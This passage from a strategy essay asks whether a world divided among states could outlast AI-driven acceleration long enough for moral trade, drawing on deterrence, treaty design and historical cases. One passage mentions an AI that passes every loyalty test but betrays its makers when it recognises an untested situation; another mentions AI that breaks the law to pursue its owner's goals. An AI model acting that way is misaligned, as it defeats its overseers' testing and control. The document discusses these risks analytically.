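States might try to stop a rival before it gets that far. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call their version of this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state that builds superintelligence can undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of it, and endangers everyone if it loses control. On this reasoning, rivals will threaten to sabotage the project, and the threat may be enough to deter it.

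A state that is behind in AI could try measures ranging from espionage and cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. Even modest sabotage could matter when leads are short. If a country were six months behind, two attacks that each delayed the leader by three months would close the gap, unless the leader retaliated in kind. Sabotage is also easier for the weaker state than ordinary balancing, because that state doesn't need to match the leader's strength or find an ally.

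Longterm Wiki lists critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They object that states can't easily observe each other's AI projects, that nobody has defined what should trigger an attack, that sabotage could escalate and that the nuclear comparison is poor.

The difficulty of observing projects seems the most damaging of these. METR had 11 weeks, internal data and a cooperative company, and its estimates of the acceleration still ranged from almost none to nearly threefold. A foreign intelligence service would usually know much less. Mowshowitz adds that the public models alone could suggest a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. A rival that relied on public releases might act too late, or attack a project that posed no special danger.

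The comparison with nuclear deterrence fails because the timing differs. Nuclear retaliation can deter an attack even if it comes afterwards, because the attacker knows it will suffer, whereas sabotage has to succeed before the leader's AI project does. Sabotage may also have to succeed repeatedly, against data centres that the leader has had time to disperse, bury or defend.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would let a rival turn its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that states will be tempted to sabotage rivals' AI projects whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy, and that the right measures can make deterrence more stable. Their claim about superpowers is close to Levy's prediction about potential hegemons, but Qin's neighbours often didn't act as that prediction would suggest. With only two leading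 AI powers, though, neither can rely on another state to balance against its rival, which removes one of the main reasons balancing failed in the past.

### Time to react, and partners to react with

The faster a state outgrows its rivals, the less time they have to respond. Coalitions usually formed against a European land power when its share reached one-third. At that point, it still had to double its strength relative to the others to equal them combined. A state that grows 3 percent a year faster than its rivals needs about 23 years to do that. One that grows 30 percent a year faster needs less than three, about as long as a government might take to negotiate and ratify a treaty.

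AI could also give better warning by helping analysts spot construction, power use and chip purchases that point to a large project, but governments would still have to decide what to do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to AGI. Participants who believed that the first to develop AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Carrying it out would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures, so the belief can be dangerous even if it is wrong.

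Two other proposals try to reduce that pressure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster, whatever course AI takes, rather than on winning the race or slowing it. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned with RAND, Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable. It might shorten the period in which nobody knows who is ahead. But it would also leave less time to correct mistakes, which seem more dangerous to me when both sides have nuclear weapons.

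Alliances could become stronger or less useful. A leading state with robot soldiers would need fewer partners than Napoleon did and have less reason to share the gains. Its opponents could combine their chips, energy and factories. AI systems that enforce agreements might help them trust each other, although Wagner's model suggests that binding agreements can also help two strong states divide up a third.

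Davidson considers a similar problem inside the winning bloc. If 100 people had equal shares of the economy, any 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first bloc. The same fear saves the weakest state in Niou and colleagues' three-state model. Davidson doubts that it would prevent a bloc here, since a shared ideology could hold the bloc together and a single country's government could stop any part of its economy from splitting off.

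Rivals may also cooperate because they face the same dangers. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race to AGI as a game that includes risks that build up for everyone, such as misuse or AI that doesn't do what its makers intended. These risks could lead the players to agree to limit the spread of the technology. Such an agreement might calm the race, but it would also protect the lead of those who already had AGI.

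### New powers without new lands

Newcomers from outside, such as the powers Dehio described at the edge of Europe, have helped keep systems divided. The present system covers the whole world, so no new great power can arrive from outside it, and the United States and China have most of the computing power that a new one would need. Cheap copying of AI models could still turn some middle-sized countries into serious powers, especially those with plenty of energy or an essential part of the chip supply chain.

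The newcomer might be a company. Davidson thinks it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a single firm could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need to monopolize the best AI, perhaps by automating its own research and buying most of the available chips. Then it would need to use its AI advantage to build machines and factories before a competitor caught up.

He puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion would pass this after nine doublings, when it would have $512 trillion. If its monopoly lasted nine more months, it would have to double its factories and robots every month to get there in time. Davidson estimates about one doubling a year just after AGI, so nine doublings would take nine years. He later came to see much faster doubling as more plausible after a burst of progress in AI software. The company's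 own government would also have strong reasons to step in, and it controls the courts, the police and the army.

### Calendar time or technical change

The historical estimate puts the chance of unification at about 0.1 percent a year, the same in 2030 as in 500 BC. If the chance depends instead on how much technology changes, a tenfold speed-up in technological change would raise it to about 1 percent a year. The chance of staying divided for a century would then fall from 90 percent to 37 percent.

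Some causes of unification, such as the uneven spread of military advantages in Bennett's simulation, should speed up with technology. Qin took 135 years to get from its main reforms to its final conquest, and at ten times the pace this would take less than 14. Other causes are tied to human lifespans and would not speed up, such as rulers dying, heirs quarrelling and conquered people remembering their old country for generations. If each group accounts for half of the 0.1 percent annual risk, a tenfold speed-up in the first group raises the total to 0.55 percent a year, which gives a system a 58 percent chance of lasting a century.

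The industrial era offers a rough test of whether the risk of conquest rises with the pace of technological change or stays the same each year. Suppose technology changed ten times as fast between 1800 and 1945 as in the earlier centuries used for the estimate. If the risk had risen in proportion, the system would have had only a 23 percent chance of staying divided throughout those 145 years, compared with 87 percent at the old rate. It did stay divided, which favours a constant yearly risk by odds of nearly four to one. This is modest evidence, since the tenfold figure is an assumption and both Napoleon and Hitler came close to ending the division. Industrial technology also spread to several great powers within decades, fast enough for them to arm against each other.

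How long a speed-up lasts also matters. If the risk of unification is 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding it for 20 years is 82 percent, compared with 98 percent at the old rate. This calculation assumes only that the old risks arrive faster. It leaves out anything that would change the risks themselves, such as sensors that could find every submarine or an economy that could double in a month.

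## Whether a divided world would last long enough for value trade

A 1 percent yearly risk of unification would hardly matter to groups that could settle their bargains within a decade, but it would almost certainly ruin a plan that needed a thousand years. So how long the world has to stay divided depends on what the groups would trade and when each has to deliver.

### What there is to trade

The main example of value trade in *Moral Trade*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2015), involves Victoria, who cares most about animals, and Paul, who cares most about global poverty. She gives 1 percent of her income to the poor, and in return he stops eating meat. Direct opponents can trade too. If Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one for gun control, their gifts roughly cancel out. Both would prefer the whole $2,000 to go to Oxfam, a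 charity they both support.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, applies this idea to the long-run future. Groups could trade because they want different places or natural resources, or because one is more patient or more willing to take risks. They could also share resources. Suppose one group values only bliss, another values mainly wisdom, and each controls 50 galaxies. If each group considered a society that was both blissful and wise 80 percent as good as the one it would build with the same resources, sharing all 100 galaxies would be worth as much to each group as having 80 galaxies to itself, instead of 50.

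Moorhouse and MacAskill expect much less from trade between views that are linear in resources, meaning that doubling the resources always doubles the value. If each side has a very specific idea of the best use of a galaxy, a mixture of the two uses will seldom be better for either side than keeping its own share. Sides with similar views may gain the least. For example, two people who worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

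This is a serious limit because linear preferences may become common. People rich enough to have satisfied their other wants may have only linear ones left, including selfish ones such as collecting galaxies. The essay's rough guess is that if one person in a thousand has altruistic preferences, about one in a hundred people with linear preferences would be altruists. Those altruists would have to achieve most of their aims with what they already owned.

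Ord's gun example suggests that even powers with linear views could gain if they stopped spending resources to thwart each other. If two powers each spent a third of their resources on arms against the other, disarming would give both of them 50% more to spend on their own aims. But each would have to trust the other to disarm.

Concentrated power can leave a rare moral view with nobody to bargain for it, and dividing the world into states only partly solves this. Suppose each of a dozen independent states has a single ruler, chosen at random. A view that 1 percent of people hold then has an 11 percent chance of having a supporter among the twelve, compared with 1 percent under a single world ruler. For a view that one person in a million holds, the chance with twelve rulers is about 1 in 83,000.

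A dozen states that let their citizens own property and make contracts would be much better for such a minority, but majorities could still ban what the minority wanted most. In a summary of the essay, Will MacAskill compares this to the ban on MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries, which may deny hedonists some of the best goods money can buy.

### Threats

Differences in values also make extortion possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gives her what she wants. Ord describes a milder version, in which someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat starts eating it in the hope that others will pay him to stop. He thinks people would stop offering such payments if the payments made things worse overall. Refusing to pay works against someone who only wants the money, but not against someone already committed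 to carrying out a threat.

Even a few such threats could do great damage. Suppose 1 percent of all resources went into carrying them out, and a unit of resources could do 100 times as much harm as it could do good. The harm would then slightly outweigh all the good that the other 99 percent produced. People with the best values may also be the least willing to make threats, so they could lose most of what they own to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

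A lasting division therefore helps value trade by keeping several bargainers in existence, but it also leaves each of them able to make threats, with no higher authority to forbid it. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied threats closely, and they doubt that a legal system able to prevent threats would necessarily be stable or acceptable to everyone.

### A deal signed once

A treaty that splits future resources could require the world to stay divided only briefly. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) presents a scenario in which the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive lead. Without a deal, the winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser gets 1. Both care about orders of magnitude, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. Each would therefore value the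 gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, while a treaty could give each of them 5,000.

The gains shrink as the winner becomes easier to predict. The table shows how many of the 10,000 units would be left after each side received just enough to prefer the deal to the gamble.

| Leader's chance of winning without a deal | Share of resources left over |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 95% | 37% |
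| 99% | 9% |

Once the leader's chance of winning passes about 92 percent, it would refuse an even split. It could therefore become too late for such a treaty while both countries were still independent and well armed. The world has to stay divided only until they sign, perhaps for a few years, but the two countries also have to stay uncertain about who would win until then.

This conclusion depends mostly on the assumption about orders of magnitude. A government that values resources linearly would consider the even gamble worth about 5,000 units, so it would gain from an even split only what it saved by not competing. Most governments probably don't value resources linearly, since they would rather be sure of surviving than gamble for a second galaxy, but an ideological movement might.

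Uncertainty also makes some moral bargains possible. In another of the essay's examples, Ava thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a certain moral theory is right, in which case resources would do 100 times as much good. Ben values resources the same whether or not the theory is right. Each will have 50 units of resources either way. Ben agrees to give Ava his 50 units if the theory proves right, and she agrees to give him 6 of hers if it doesn't. The trade nearly doubles the good Ava can expect to do and slightly increases the resources Ben can expect to have.

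Ava can't do much better than that with only one partner of her own size, because she has already bought everything Ben would have had if the theory were right. In a large market where few people shared her view, she could do about nine times as much good as without trade. A world with many independent owners of resources is therefore much better for this sort of bargain than one with two great powers, even if both stay divided equally long.

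Value trade is supposed to help people who have thought hard about what is right, but an early, hurried treaty would come before most of that thinking. The essay cites the vouchers for shares of national wealth that Russia gave its citizens in the 1990s. Most people sold them almost at once for very little, and a few insiders became enormously rich. The essay suggests capping the share of future resources that anyone can sign away, perhaps at 10 percent. A treaty could also settle who owns what and let the owners decide later how to use it, which would keep most later trades possible.

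### A payment that comes later

Signing a treaty is quick, but the 5,000 units arrive later, when one side may be strong enough to keep everything. In many value trades, one group likewise gives something up now in return for a promise about the distant future.

Suppose a party gives up 1 unit of value now for a return of 3 units later, and loses the return if one power takes over in the meantime. If the yearly risk of a takeover is *h*, a return due in *t* years is worth 3e^(−*ht*) on average. The trade is worth making if this is more than 1, which is true for delays of less than ln 3 / *h* years. That limit is about 1,100 years at the rough historical rate of 0.1 percent a year, and about 110 years at 1 percent.

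If the return is worth only 1.1, the longest acceptable delay falls to 95 years at the lower risk and less than 10 at the higher. An impatient party that discounts the future by 1 percent a year would wait at most 100 years for the return of 3, even at the lower risk.

The calculation assumes that the other party will keep its side of the deal if it still can. Ord regards trust as the main practical obstacle to moral trade. Victoria can't watch everything Paul eats, so she has to trust him to keep his promise year after year. She also has to believe that he wouldn't have given up meat anyway, which Paul himself may not know. Friends can manage this for a year or so, but it is much harder for countries over a century, because nobody can say what a country would have done in that time without the deal.

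Ord suggests that the parties could deposit money with a third party and forfeit it if they break the agreement. But this works only if they already own enough for the deposit to outweigh what they would gain by breaking it, which a country with 10 units can't do if it could gain 10,000.

### Bargaining without an end

Some bargains can't be written in advance because people change their minds, discover new resources and create new kinds of beings with values of their own. Governments sometimes deal with this by planning to talk again. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a possible review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know what the continent's resources would be worth. Forethought's 2026 essay points out that this is difficult when power is shifting. If one side has pulled ahead by the review date, it can demand better terms, and both sides may race to be stronger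 by then.

Bargaining can continue forever only if the world never unifies. If the yearly risk of unification is constant, however small, the chance of staying divided eventually falls to nearly zero. If the risk falls quickly enough, however, the world could stay divided forever. Suppose the risk is 0.1 percent a year in the first century and then halves every century. The yearly risks over all future time add up to only 0.2, so the chance that the world stays divided forever is e^(−0.2), or 82 percent.

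Settling space might reduce the risk that division ends too soon for value trade. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) suggests that star systems may be so much easier to defend than to attack that whoever first holds them could keep them indefinitely. Division would then have to last only until the powers had shared out the stars, which could be soon after AI begins to speed up technology. But according to the essay, one country or alliance is also likely to become far stronger than all the others during that period. And no one has been able to test whether star systems are easy to defend.

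### Who would enforce an unbreakable contract

Moorhouse and MacAskill think superintelligence could make contracts "iron-clad", so the parties would no longer have to trust each other. *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes how two countries might do this. They would train an AI system to understand their treaty and aim to enforce it, and build all their military and police AI to obey the treaty. They could store copies of the enforcing system in many places and consult the original version to check that later ones hadn't drifted.

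*Treaty-Following AI*, a legal paper, makes a more modest proposal, in which AI agents would carry out their government's instructions but refuse any that would breach a particular treaty. A president whose army consisted of such agents couldn't make it break the treaty. *Law-Following AI 3* argues that without this kind of safeguard, AI may make promises between countries close to building AGI less believable, because a system designed only to pursue its owner's goals may break the law to achieve them.

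Each country would have to be sure of all the other's systems, since one hidden factory making disobedient robots might be enough to win. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) discuss checking an AI's loyalty by running copies of it through simulated crises and examining its internal computations for signs of other goals. But a disloyal system might behave well in every test and betray its makers only in a situation that it could recognise and the testers couldn't simulate. Finnveden et al. think it more likely than not that developers could eventually make AI transparent enough to deal with this, if they were willing to pay for it.

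Those tests suit an institution checking its own machines. A treaty requires governments to let a rival inspect the software that runs their armed forces, and the rival could learn how to defeat those forces. *Treaty-Following AI* lists intrusive monitoring among the main obstacles to agreements about advanced AI, along with loopholes and the difficulty of enforcing promises to share the benefits later.

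Forethought's 2026 essay considers several other ways to hold great powers to a deal:

| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growing in step | Each side punishes small breaches before either can win outright | One side may build a decisive weapon in secret |
| Self-punishment | Each side gives AI systems the power to damage its own country if it cheats | The other side has to verify that the systems work |
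| A joint enforcer | Both sides build an impartial, AI-controlled military | Whoever captured it would control everything |
| Merging | Each side comes to depend on functions they run together | It takes a long time, and a side that expects to win may leave |

A joint enforcer would have to be stronger than either country. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI-based institutions could last for millions of years, but they assume an institution with uncontested military and economic power. The most durable contract would therefore need an enforcer close to Wendt's world state. Under this plan, the world would have to stay divided only until the enforcer existed. The terms would matter a great deal, because a party that had agreed to a bad deal could never escape it by force.

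### Religious peace in 1555 and 1648

The German lands of the Holy Roman Empire are a test of whether division makes rivals bargain over values. In 1547 the Catholic emperor Charles V defeated the leading Protestant princes, and the next year he imposed a mostly Catholic religious settlement on them. In 1552 several princes allied with France and drove him out of Innsbruck. His side offered real terms only after this. The Peace of Augsburg of 1555 let each prince choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his own territory, and let subjects who disagreed sell their property and leave.

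The empire then went 63 years without a general religious war. In 1629, when Emperor Ferdinand II was winning the Thirty Years' War, he ordered Protestants to return all the church land they had taken since 1552. Sweden invaded the following year, and the war continued until the Peace of Westphalia in 1648.

In both cases the emperors dictated terms when they were winning and compromised when they couldn't win. This is good evidence that a balance of power encourages bargaining, since the dynasty and its religion were the same throughout. Division alone wasn't enough to produce a settlement, though. The empire was as divided in 1630 as in 1650, and its princes fought for three decades before they settled.

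The Peace of Westphalia (1648) addressed several problems that value trade would also face. The Catholic and Protestant members of the Holy Roman Empire's assembly had to settle religious questions by agreement, so a majority couldn't outlaw the minority's faith. France and Sweden, which had interests of their own, guaranteed the treaty as outside enforcers. The negotiators also assigned church property according to who held it in 1624, so that neither side could gain by seizing more. The settlement lasted, with some violations, until the empire dissolved in 1806.

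These were compromises between people who broadly agreed on the goal, the salvation of souls, but disagreed about how to achieve it. Moorhouse and MacAskill would expect people with such views to gain little from trade, and most of what the parties gained was an end to the fighting. The settlements also covered only groups that had armies to defend them. Calvinists got nothing in 1555 but won legal recognition in 1648, when they had the support of several princes. Anabaptists had no princes on their side and got nothing either time. A minority of one in a million would be in the Anabaptists' position unless it owned something that others wanted.

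### When the system outlives its members

Poland shows how a bargain between rivals can destroy a third party. In 1772 Austria and Russia were close to war over Russian gains from the Ottoman Empire. Prussia helped arrange a settlement in which all three took land from Poland instead. Poland adopted a reforming constitution in 1791, Russia invaded the next year, and by 1795 the three powers had divided the rest of the country. In 1797 they agreed to suppress its name.

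The partitions kept the three powers roughly balanced, and Europe stayed divided. But for 123 years the Poles had no chance to carry out their own plans. Poland's constitution had made the country easier to attack. For much of the previous century, a single deputy could block any decision of its parliament. Such a rule protects minorities from majorities, but it also let a foreign government paralyse the state by bribing one deputy.

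Charles Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. If they disappeared at a steady rate, each had about a 0.75 percent chance of disappearing in a given year, several times the estimated risk that the whole system would unify. For a group to receive a payment it is waiting for, the world must stay divided, and both the group and the party that owes it must survive. The table applies these rates to the earlier example of paying 1 now for a return of 3.

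| What has to last until the payment | Yearly risk | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|---|
| Only the division of the system | 0.1% | 1,100 years |
| The division and one of the parties | 0.85% | 130 years |
| The division and both parties | 1.6% | 69 years |

The rate at which Tilly's 500 states disappeared is too pessimistic a guide for great powers. Most of those states were small, while France, England and Russia all lasted from 1500 to 1900. Some of the others joined larger states by marriage or agreement, and a successor may honour the promises of the state it absorbed. Fazal also finds that states rarely die now, which suggests a lower risk. But the groups that most need value trade are small minorities, so the record of small states is more relevant to them.

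### Trade after unification

Some bargaining can survive unification, because an empire may find it easier to leave its subjects alone. The Ottomans let Christians and Jews run their own religious courts in return for a special tax and a lower legal status. Both sides gained something, but only the sultan could change the terms.

Such an arrangement can be undone, as it was in France. In 1598 the Edict of Nantes gave Protestants the right to worship in many places, and the king also let them garrison fortified towns as a guarantee. The crown took away their military strongholds in 1629 but left them their religious rights. Louis XIV abolished those rights in 1685, and perhaps 200,000 Protestants fled, many to the Netherlands, England and Prussia. They had somewhere to go because Europe was still divided, whereas in a universal empire they would have had to conform or hide.

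A strong central government can also change what a minority wants. Moorhouse and MacAskill recall that the Mormon Church treated polygamy as a religious practice until it came under intense pressure from the US government. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, and nobody in the mainstream Church would bargain for it.

Federations give their members firmer rights than empires do, because the members keep some power of their own. Deudney describes the United States between 1787 and 1861 as a union in which states bound one another by consent, distinct from both anarchy and empire. The states gave up the right to make war on each other, but they kept their own militias, and the federal army was small. A similar union could unite the world while preserving the division of power that bargaining needs.

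The American union also rested on a moral compromise. Its constitution prevented Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and it required states to return those who escaped. Delegates who disliked slavery accepted these terms to get a union. The nearly 700,000 enslaved people in the country had no say in the compromise, though they suffered most of the harm from it. The compromise held for 74 years, until the southern states tried to leave and the Civil War began.

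Ord warns that moral trade can make things worse by the standards of people outside it, though he thinks this would seldom outweigh the benefits if people of all views took part, which they did not in 1787. Moorhouse and MacAskill hope that people who care about the welfare of digital beings could trade for better treatment of them with a majority that doesn't care much either way. This could work if treating digital beings well required little of the majority. But enslaved people were worth a great deal to their owners, and opponents of slavery in 1787 had little to offer that the owners would have accepted.
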